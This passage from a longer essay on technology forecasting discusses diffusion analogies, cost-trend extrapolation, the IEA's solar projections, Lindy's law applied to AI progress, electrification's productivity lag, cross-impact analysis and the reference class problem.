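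An average error of about half a product's yearly sales is not obviously worse than what companies have achieved. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study of 16 firms in which forecasts for new consumer products had an average error of 49 per cent. Unlike the forecaster in the electronics test, though, the firms did not know how large their markets would turn out to be. Goodwin and colleagues obtained m, the market size, for each target by fitting a Bass curve to its actual later sales. They did this because companies usually estimate m separately, from surveys or population data, and they acknowledge that it makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would be in use. The ranking of the methods is still informative because every method had the same help, but the 53 per cent is best read as the error when the forecaster already knows the market size.

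Cronrath and Zock, in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations by Analogies*, fitted the Bass model to pagers in Europe, assuming that pagers had the same potential market as mobile phones, 770 million users. Pager use in fact levelled off at about 3.5 million, less than half of one per cent of that market, because mobile phones did everything a pager did and also let people talk. The fitted values (p of about 0.00013 and q of about 0.144) put the peak in new adoptions 49 years after the start of the series, in about 2029. This is not a failed forecast, because Cronrath and Zock deliberately extended the curve past the point where phones took over. But someone with only the early pager sales and a survey of how many people wanted to be reachable could have drawn much the same curve.

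Another problem in the electronics test was that products launched after 1995 tended to have a higher q, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier data. Short sales records exaggerate q, and the newer products had short records, but Goodwin and colleagues found a rise even after allowing for this. They put the rise at 0.485, though strictly that is the gap their equation gives for a product with no years of data. For a ten-year record, the average length among the targets, the equation gives about 0.28. Their regression forecasts of q were too low by 0.26 on average.

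An error of that size changes the forecast date considerably. Suppose a new product will behave like product B, with a p of 0.02 and a q of 0.60, but the forecaster uses a q of 0.34, based on older products. The forecaster will then predict a peak 7.9 years after launch, when the real one comes after 5.5. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have made word of mouth more powerful, and cite others who think that prices fell faster for newer products. A forecaster in 1995 could have used either explanation to raise q, but only by reasoning about causes, because every product with a complete adoption curve came from before the change.

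As a remedy, Goodwin and colleagues suggest either using recent products despite their short records or using older ones and adjusting q upwards. They acknowledge that they left out products with fewer than five years of sales, so their set of analogies favours those that lasted. A curve borrowed from such a set estimates when a product will be adopted, assuming it survives.

### Extending a measured trend

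Once a technology has a few years of data, forecasters can extrapolate from its own record instead of relying on the records of other technologies. There are many ways to do this. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies of trend extrapolation, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. One simple method has been tested unusually thoroughly.

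Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost or price series for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their model is a version of Moore's law with chance added:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. It was −0.02 for electric cookers and −0.50 for transistors, which means transistor costs fell by about 40 per cent a year. A shock is permanent in this model. If a shortage of materials makes solar modules more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price.

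To test it, Farmer and Lafond used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened next. They estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes and forecast each later year in the series, up to twenty years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts, although many of them overlap and so are far from independent.

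The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the model predicts. If the forecaster estimates the drift from n past changes and looks τ years ahead, the mean squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/n

The first term comes from shocks, which accumulate from year to year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds to the forecast error every year. When the drift is estimated from five past changes, the typical error is about 5 times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and about 9 times as large at twenty years. With 33 past changes, these ratios fall to 3.6 and 5.6. Longer records improved the hindcasts, which suggests that the underlying rates of progress were fairly steady.

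Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a parameter for this correlation and set it to match the errors they had observed. That fitting partly guarantees that the model matches the overall size of the errors. The model also matches how errors grow over twenty different horizons, which is more impressive because one parameter could not have produced that match by itself.

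The method gives a wide range for solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. The price was 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents in 2013 money, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent.

The same formula can also estimate timing. Suppose someone in 2013 wanted to know when the price would halve. The trend alone gives seven years. With the uncertainty included, the chance that the price is below half its 2013 level is about 24 per cent after four years, 50 per cent after seven and 78 per cent after fourteen. Even with a steady trend and a long record, the date is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

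These results exclude technologies that did not improve. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide which technologies had improved, so they left out American nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

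A falling price does not by itself show how much of a technology people will install, and the best-known errors in forecasting solar power concern installations. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual World Energy Outlook, whose projections companies and ministries use widely. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted its solar projections against what happened. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), he says that every edition since 2002 had assumed "the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

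According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency updated its starting point to the latest, higher figure every year, then drew much the same flat line from it. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual installations declined to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 605 gigawatts in 2025, by the agency's own count in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). For the 2018 projection to come true, annual installations would have to fall by 85 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

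The agency's projections can be partly defended because its main scenario, the New Policies Scenario, started from announced policies, and such a projection will miss whatever governments decide later. In 2022 the agency attributed a large upward revision partly to a wave of new policies, as Gabbatiss (2022) reports in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. This defence does not cover the agency's five-year renewable energy outlooks, which were meant as forecasts and erred in the same direction. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found that they repeatedly showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady at a lower rate, when growth had increased every year for a decade.

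A journal study of all the agency's Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarised, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar were much too low. Expecting next year to resemble this year works well for energy demand, which changes slowly, but fails for something that grows quickly.

The misses are less independent than they look, because in all twenty editions the agency wrongly expected the same trend to stop. It should have used its record of errors to correct its solar forecasts upwards, even without understanding why solar was growing. But the misses are poor evidence of how long fast growth lasts in technology generally. To estimate that, a forecaster would need to study many trends, including those that stopped.

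### How long an unexplained trend should last

The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a default in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He is answering people who dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress by saying that every exponential curve eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve. He agrees, but objects that knowing this isn't enough to predict when the curve will flatten. His examples include the solar forecasts, United Nations projections that keep expecting falling birth rates to level off, and a paper from early 2026 whose S-curve for AI capabilities was, by his account, too low for the next model.

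He advises working out what drives the trend, if possible. Someone who cannot should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. He compares this to passing a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. An eruption within the hour is quite likely if the sign reads ten minutes, but not if it reads 100,000 years.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend lasts T years in total, and the forecaster comes across it after a years, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in its life. Then a/T, the fraction already past, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next b years if T is less than a + b, or in other words if a/T is greater than a/(a + b). The probability of that is

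1 − a/(a + b) = b/(a + b)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 the trend is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. He admits the starting date is somewhat arbitrary, since one could also start with GPT-1, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2018 (he gives the year as 2017). The estimate depends on this choice, particularly for someone who thinks the trend changed more recently.

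| Year the trend began | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years | Median time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 years | 20% | 8 years |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2023 | 3 years | 40% | 3 years |

Alexander writes that such a trend will continue "on average" for as long again, and also that this is the median. Only the median is right, because the chance of lasting at least b more years, a/(a + b), falls so slowly as b increases that the mean is infinite. For a seven-year trend, the middle half of the distribution runs from about 2.3 to 21 more years, and the middle 90 per cent from about four months to 133 years. The rule therefore gives very little support for naming a year.

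The rule is more useful as a correction to trend extrapolation. If a trend has held for seven years and would reach some threshold in five more, the rule gives it a 7 in 12 chance, about 58 per cent, of lasting that long. A forecaster who reads the date off the extended line assumes the trend is certain to last until then.

The rule's assumption is questionable because people do not come across trends at random moments. They tend to notice a trend after it has run long enough to be impressive, when it may well be late in its life. The 22 per cent also covers any change in the trend, including speeding up, so the probability of a slowdown is lower if some changes are accelerations.

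### The case for expecting a slowdown

Alexander's examples are all of people who expected a trend to flatten sooner than it did. Examples of the opposite mistake are just as easy to find. The start-ups that designed reusable rockets in the late 1990s were relying on a boom in satellite launches that soon faded. People usually extend a trend because recent progress has been spectacular. Such progress is partly luck, which is a reason to expect somewhat slower progress afterwards even when nothing in particular has gone wrong. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts provide weak evidence of this. At horizons beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, though few of their series were long enough to test it.

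Growth in adoption slows even when p, q and m stay constant. The total number of adopters of product A grows by 39 per cent between the fifth and sixth years, by 20 per cent between the tenth and eleventh, and by 7 per cent between the fifteenth and sixteenth. Lindy's law is unsuitable for forecasting the share of households with a telephone, because the share cannot pass 100 per cent and the forecaster can see how close it is. Adoption can also stall earlier because a complementary product or service is missing.

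Many trends in performance also depend on an input that has to keep growing. Suppose progress in a technology requires spending to double every year, and this spending has reached 1 per cent of national income. After seven more years it would reach 128 per cent. If the trend has already lasted seven years, Lindy's law gives a median of seven more, and a forecaster can rule that out without knowing anything about the technology's physical limits. Alexander himself says that forecasters who study the dynamics of AI think its current rate of scaling can continue for another few years, and are unsure whether it could speed up after that.

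A limit on one design is weaker evidence that a trend will stop than a limit on spending, because another design may take over. Alexander describes the aircraft speed record as rising through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. A forecast of the record based on the top speed of propeller aircraft would have been far too low, even if that speed had been calculated correctly. The record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engine.

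Solar power may now test both views. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* that the IEA's November 2026 forecast is for 3,600 gigawatts of new capacity from 2026 to 2031. That is 600 gigawatts a year, almost exactly the 2025 level, so the agency has again forecast no growth in annual installations. Annual installations grew by about 12 per cent in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). If they kept growing at that rate, the six-year total would be about 5,500 gigawatts.

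This time, a policy change in China is a reason to expect a break in the trend. China installed more than half of the 2025 total, and PV Tech reports that developers there hurried to finish projects before the government replaced fixed prices with auctions, then slowed down in the second half of the year. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* suggests that the effect has reached the world total for renewable energy. But Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) describes faster growth in India, South-East Asia, Africa and the Middle East, where disruption to fuel supplies since the start of the Iran war has strengthened the case for solar. It is reasonable to expect more than 3,600 gigawatts given the agency's record, but well under 5,500 given the change in China.

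## Estimating how technologies will affect one another

Many technologies become useful only when something else is in place, and most of them change the demand for older technologies. Adoption curves and price trends treat each technology as if it spread by itself, so a forecaster can get the adoption curve right and still be badly wrong about the effects. The best-documented example is the electrification of American factories.

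### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had spread widely while measured productivity grew slowly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. The incandescent lamp dated from 1879 and the first central power stations from 1881. In 1899, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

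Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' reports from the time to explain the delay. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in the whole room.

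Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. For the next decade or so, most buyers put the motor where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. During the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. The last stage was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and there were no shafts.

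Unit drive saved energy, but energy was usually only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. Manufacturers gained more from being able to change the layout of their factories. They could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and extend a building without rehanging its shafts. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had already chosen electric drive and were pleased enough with it to describe it at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less.

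To get the full benefit of unit drive, a manufacturer needed a building laid out for separate motors, which often meant putting up a new one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to this need, since it didn't pay to replace a steam-era plant that still worked. Unit drive also required machine tools that could carry their own motors, and often five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Many factories also had to wait for cheap electricity from utilities. Manufacturers generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent of it.

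Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far productivity lagged behind the motors.

| Year | Electric motors' share of drive capacity (%) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the motors' share more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next decade output per hour rose by 72 per cent. Even a perfect forecast in 1909 of how many motors factories would buy would not have been enough to predict when productivity would start rising quickly.

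Electrification was only one cause of the boom. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than many separate inventions. Industries that electrified more also made better use of their capital. But mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to reorganise work even without electrification. Ford's assembly methods were spreading at the same time. David and Wright attribute the boom to the new factories and the new labour market together, and their evidence does not show how much either would have raised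 productivity alone.

### General-purpose technologies and their delays

Electricity, steam and computing are economists' standard examples of general-purpose technologies. David and Wright define the term using the criteria of Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw, which they consider the most carefully developed. Under these criteria, a general-purpose technology has wide scope for improvement, applies to a broad range of uses, can go into many products and processes, and has strong complementarities with other technologies.

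*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. The estimate includes the growing stock of steam engines and railways per worker, and the falling cost of the power and transport they provided.

| Period | Steam's contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
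| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so the peak came between 81 and 101 years later. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years in this working paper. In the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), he puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. For electricity, he gives a lag of about 40 years from the first commercial power stations.

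Steam power was slow to bring benefits mainly because it was expensive. As late as 1830, British industry got no more power from steam than from water. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but textile mills could not use them economically until the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from about £20 in 1830 to £8 in 1870. Crafts's estimates leave out any gains other industries made by reorganising around steam. He thinks these gains were also larger after 1850. If so, including them would strengthen his conclusion that the benefits came late.

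Computing had an effect sooner than steam. For comparison, Crafts uses American estimates that computing contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to growth from 1974 to 1990, already well above steam's highest contribution, and 1.79 points from 1996 to 2001. David's comparison with electricity therefore correctly suggested that computing's contribution would rise. It was much less useful for dating the acceleration, because a 40-year lag gives a date only after someone decides which year in the history of computing corresponds to 1881. Counting from the commercial computers of 1951 gives 1991, and from the first microprocessor in 1971 gives 2011. In a longer version of the essay, David (1989) warned that the analogy would have many limitations if readers took it very literally.

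These lags are also hard to use as a reference class. The definition Crafts uses requires that a technology eventually "comes to be widely used", so the class contains only successes, and nobody can be sure at the start whether a new technology qualifies. Researchers also disagree about which technologies belong in it. Lipsey and his co-authors include lasers, the internet and the factory system, while David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions.

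Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, suggest why productivity may look poor at first even when a general-purpose technology is working. Firms that adopt one also have to invest in things like training and reorganisation, which national accounts measure badly. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make one unit each, and for a year the owner has 10 of them reorganise the plant. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10 per cent, although the ten are producing something valuable. The next year all 100 make goods again and produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, which overstates the improvement because the statistics missed the investment that made it possible. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

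*The Productivity J-Curve*, a working paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), corrects American total factor productivity for investments of this kind related to computer hardware and software. The corrected level was 11.3 per cent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 per cent a year in between, so on these estimates official figures were still understating growth decades after firms began buying computers.

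The J-curve is a reason not to treat early disappointment as proof of failure, but it is not evidence that a technology will succeed. For years, official figures can show high spending and little benefit both for a technology that will transform an industry and for one on which firms are wasting their money. The same caution applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence that cite electricity's slow start.

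### Getting the direction wrong

Engineers who wrote about factory motors mostly foresaw the direction of change but misjudged its speed. In 1904 one of them, G. S. Dunn, was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. More than twenty years later, an engineer at General Electric still found it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing the details of the factory. In other cases, people have been wrong about the direction too.

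As Odlyzko explains in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the number of horses grew after railways arrived, and in Britain it did not peak until 1905, 75 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. Supporters and opponents of railways had both expected them to do away with the horse. Trains carried goods cheaply between stations, but they could not collect from a farm or deliver to a shop. As trade grew, there was more to cart to the station, and the railways themselves used horses to move wagons around their yards.

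A new technology can take work from an older one and also create more work for it, so whether the older technology gains or loses depends on which effect is larger. Suppose horses do 100 units of work, 60 on long journeys and 40 on short ones, and trains take over 50 of the long-distance units. Horses then have less work overall unless the short journeys grow to more than 90 units. If the short journeys triple, the total rises to 130. A forecaster in 1830 could have thought of both effects, but would also have needed to estimate how much trade would grow.

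Odlyzko concludes that new technologies often strengthen the ones they were supposed to replace. For about two centuries, he writes, people have predicted that better communications would reduce travel, but the two have grown together. For instance, someone who works from home may make more trips to meet clients.

He gives no figures for this, and parallel growth is weaker evidence than it seems. People tend to travel and communicate more as they become richer, so both could rise even if every phone call replaced part of a journey. The example of horses has a similar problem. Britain's economy was growing for many reasons, and the number of horses in 1905 does not show how many there would have been without railways. The forecast that horses would soon disappear was plainly wrong, but it is harder to tell whether railways increased their number.

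Mobile phones replaced pagers, but they could do everything a pager did, whereas a train could not reach the customer's door. Asking which parts of an older technology's job a new one cannot do is probably a better way to judge whether the new one will increase or reduce the older one's use than assuming, as a general rule, that old technologies survive.

### A missing engine

Sometimes the complement that a technology needs does not exist yet. Evans, in *Not even wrong*, gives the example of Hiram Maxim, an inventor who worked on a flying machine in the late nineteenth century. By his own account, Maxim had everything about flight working except the engine, because he could not build a steam engine with enough power for its weight. The internal combustion engine later removed the obstacle. (An inventor explaining his own failure has some reason to blame the one part he could not get, so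 the rest of the machine may have been less ready than he believed.)

Evans contrasts this with early pocket computers such as Apple's Newton. They were too weak to be much use, but anyone who trusted Moore's law could estimate roughly when better chips would arrive. Maxim had no such trend to extend, because he needed a different kind of engine from the one he was improving. Evans says that hoping for something new without knowing what or when "is not a plan", and suggests asking what would have to change for the technology to work.

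Delays and missing complements are common enough in these histories that a forecaster should allow for them when estimating a new technology's economic effects. The histories are much less helpful for identifying the missing complement, because it differed from case to case. Steam needed better boilers, electric motors needed new buildings and cheap central power, and aircraft needed a different engine. According to Devine, the earlier change from water power to steam involved nothing like the factory redesign that came with electricity.

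People who identified a complement in advance relied on the details of the technology. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the electric motor. He was right about what was needed, but a 1928 textbook still described building motors into machine tools as only a trend.

### Cross-impact analysis

If history does not settle how two developments will interact, forecasters can use cross-impact analysis to write down their assumptions. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966 and first used it in *Future*, a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away. Each card described an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to determine whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968.

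Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, sets out the procedure, which has six main steps:

1. List the events that matter, usually 10 to 40 of them.
2. Estimate the probability that each will occur by a given date.
3. For each pair, estimate the probability of one event if the other occurs, in both directions.
4. Check that these estimates are consistent with the original ones.
5. Have a computer play through the list many times, adjusting the probabilities of the other events as it decides each one, and count how often each event occurs.
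6. Change one estimate and run the program again to see how much depends on it.

With only two events, the forecaster can do the calculation by hand. Let A be a national charging network, with a 60 per cent chance of being ready by some date. Let B be electric vans outselling diesel ones, with a 50 per cent chance if the network is ready and 10 per cent if it isn't. Then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

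Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a network will be built (A) at 60 per cent, and the chance that van sales will reach a given level (B) at 50 per cent with the network and 10 per cent without it. The overall chance of B is then 34 per cent. If good news about the network raises the chance of A to 80 per cent, the chance of B rises to 42 per cent, and the forecaster doesn't have to rethink the market for vans. Past construction projects might supply a base rate for the 60 per cent. The 50 and 10 per cent figures will depend more on judgement, because there are few comparable cases of van sales with and without such a network.

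A product that needs two complements is harder to forecast. Suppose each complement has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time. Multiplying the two chances gives a 36 per cent chance that both will, but this is correct only if they are independent, meaning that the arrival of one would not change the chance of the other. In 100 equally likely futures, each complement would arrive in 60, so both would arrive in at least 20 and possibly as many as 60.

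| How the two complements are related | Both arrive (%) | Only one arrives (%) | Neither arrives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide as rarely as possible | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| They are independent | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| They always coincide | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If two complements each have a 60 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that both arrive can be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. It will be towards the top of that range if they depend on the same thing, such as one government programme that pays for both, and towards the bottom if they compete for the same money or engineers. Separate histories of the two complements, however complete, cannot narrow the range. For that, the forecaster needs past cases in which both could have arrived, or an argument about what would cause each. With three complements at 60 per cent each, the range runs from 0 to 60 per cent, and the chance is about 22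 per cent if they are independent. The product's own chance of success is at most the chance that all its complements arrive, since it may fail even with every one in place.

Gordon uses the same arithmetic to check consistency in step 4, but estimates can pass his check and still contradict each other. In his example about the chemical industry, there is a 25 per cent chance that companies will do much of their research on computers and a 20 per cent chance that returns on conventional research will decline. If computer research arrives, the chance of declining returns drops to 5 per cent. If returns decline, the chance of computer research rises to 50 per cent. Both of these revised figures are within Gordon's limits, but the 5 per cent figure implies that both events happen in about 1 per cent of futures (0.25 × 0.05), while the 50 per cent figure implies 10 per cent (0.20 × 0.50).

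The estimates probably conflict because they describe causes. Poor returns would push companies towards computers, and computers would then improve the returns. This reasoning is sensible, but the forecaster has to specify which event comes first before turning it into probabilities.

The computer run in step 5 can also distort the estimates. When Gordon made computer research certain, the run gave a 13 per cent chance of declining returns, although his table gives 5 per cent for that situation. This is because the program processes events in random order. In about half the plays, it would have calculated the outcome for returns before reaching computer research, using the original 20 per cent, and the average of 20 and 5 is 12.5. Someone who wants to know the effect of an event that has already happened should use the table's 5 per cent.

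The method is also laborious. Ten events require 90 conditional estimates and forty require 1,560, and Gordon warns that participants may well fall asleep before they finish. The estimates also cover only pairs of events, whereas a factory owner in 1910 needed a suitable building, suitable machine tools and cheap power all at once.

Gordon helped invent the method, but he calls it "unproved" that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. He thinks a major benefit is what participants learn when their estimates conflict. A forecaster can get much of that benefit by estimating conditional probabilities for just the three or four events that matter most to the target and writing down a reason for each estimate.

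## What history leaves undecided

By this stage the forecaster has base rates, a range of dates and some estimates of how the target depends on other developments. More research will usually improve these figures but will rarely turn them into a single answer, because the historical record lacks some of what the forecaster needs.

### Which resemblance to count

Suppose a company wants to know whether half of a country's households will own a cooking robot within 25 years of its launch. One researcher counts earlier machines that took over a household chore and finds that three out of five reached half of households in that time. Another counts household devices that cost more than two months' wages at launch and finds that one out of nine did. (These figures are invented.) The robot belongs to both classes, and both researchers fixed their rule before counting and made no mistakes.

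The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability face their own versions of the reference class problem. Many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of a class in which something happens. Defining probability as a degree of belief seems to avoid the problem, since someone can hold a 40 per cent degree of belief without naming a class. Devanesan (2023) makes a point related to Hájek's about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor may call a probability her degree of belief about one patient, but she still has to decide which objective considerations to base it on. The company likewise has to decide whether the robot's usefulness or its price matters more.

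An older remedy, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Suppose only two of the earlier devices were both chore-saving and expensive, and one of them succeeded. They resemble the robot more closely than the others, but two cases provide almost no evidence. Adding a third condition, such as needing a network connection, might leave no cases.

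People who agree on the historical cases can still disagree about which pattern to extend. Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. Something is "grue" if it is first examined before 2030 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman answered, roughly, that people should prefer terms with a long history of use in predictions. That rules out "grue", but it doesn't settle the choice between two familiar patterns.

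Working hours are a practical example. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, report that the working week in American manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and that at this rate it would have reached 25.4 hours by 2015. Their figure assumes that the week loses the same number of hours each year. If it had lost the same percentage each year instead, it would have reached about 32 hours. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a fifteen-hour week. The straight line reaches it in about 2049 and the constant percentage in about 2153. Neither pattern is strange, and the same two numbers support both. (In 2015 the week was in fact a little over 40 hours.)

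### A handful of cases

Technologies that resemble the target closely are usually few, and a small class gives a wide range. A standard way to calculate the range is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before any counting. If s of n past cases succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one will is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

| Class | Successes | Estimate for the next case (%) | 90% range for the underlying rate (%) |
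|---|---|---|---|
| Chore-saving machines | 3 of 5 | 57 | 27 to 85 |
| Expensive household devices | 1 of 9 | 18 | 4 to 39 |
| Devices in both classes | 1 of 2 | 50 | 14 to 86 |
| A large class, for comparison | 60 of 100 | 60 | 52 to 68 |

With three successes in five, there is still about a one in three chance that the underlying rate is below half. The estimate also depends heavily on how the researcher classifies each case. If one of the two failures had reached 48 per cent of households and the researcher counted it as a success, the estimate would rise from 57 to 71 per cent.

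The uniform prior is itself a judgement. Before counting, a sceptic might believe that about one in ten new household devices succeeds, and hold that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases. After three successes in five, her estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 27 per cent, less than half the figure in the table. With 60 successes in 100 cases, the two priors would give 60 and 55 per cent, so the choice between them would matter much less.

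The width of the range doesn't affect a bet on the robot alone, because the chance of success is 57 per cent whether that figure comes from five cases or five hundred. The width matters when new evidence arrives. One more failure would lower an estimate based on five cases to 50 per cent, but an estimate based on 100 cases would fall by less than one percentage point.

These ranges also assume that the cases are independent. Five machines that spread through the same country in the same decades all benefited from the same growth in wages and electricity supply, so they may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent cases. At the extreme, the forecaster has a single process to study. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought anyone looking for a law of human history was in this position. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he compares such a person to someone who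 has carefully watched one caterpillar and wants to predict what it will turn into. Biologists can predict the butterfly only because people have already watched other caterpillars change.

### Whether the process is still the same

A past base rate applies to the technology being forecast only if the causes that produced it still operate. Consumer electronics launched after 1995, for instance, spread faster than older products had. The chore-saving machines may have spread while many homes were getting electricity for the first time and their owners were buying appliances to use it, whereas the robot's buyers have always had electricity.

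Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something important has changed, and has no idea what the robot's prospects would be in that case. Its chance of success is then

0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × (chance of success if things have changed)

which could be anything from 40 to 70 per cent. The class of five machines supplies the 57. The forecaster has to get the other two numbers from reasoning about causes.

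Waiting for more cases is a slow way to find out whether the success rate for such machines has changed, because each case would need 25 years to produce a result. Even if the true rate has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least two of the next five will succeed, and two successes wouldn't look very different from the three expected at the old rate.

### One member of the class

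Even when the class is large and the process is stable, a base rate can hide differences between cases. Suppose chore-saving machines succeed 90 per cent of the time if they fit into an ordinary kitchen and 30 per cent of the time if buyers have to rebuild the kitchen, and there are equal numbers of each. The base rate is 60 per cent, but no machine in the class has a 60 per cent chance. A bank that lends to all the manufacturers can rely on the base rate, but a company with one robot needs to know which group its robot is in, and five past cases are too few to show that there are two groups.

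*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* makes a similar distinction for statistics and machine learning. Making many predictions at once eases the problem, and purely statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. Technology forecasters usually ask about individual cases.

A forecaster can reasonably use the base rate as the forecast if nothing distinguishes the target from the rest of its class, but has to examine the target to support that assumption.

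### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper had a more radical objection, which would apply however many cases the forecaster had. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he claimed to have shown, by logic alone, that nobody can predict the future course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
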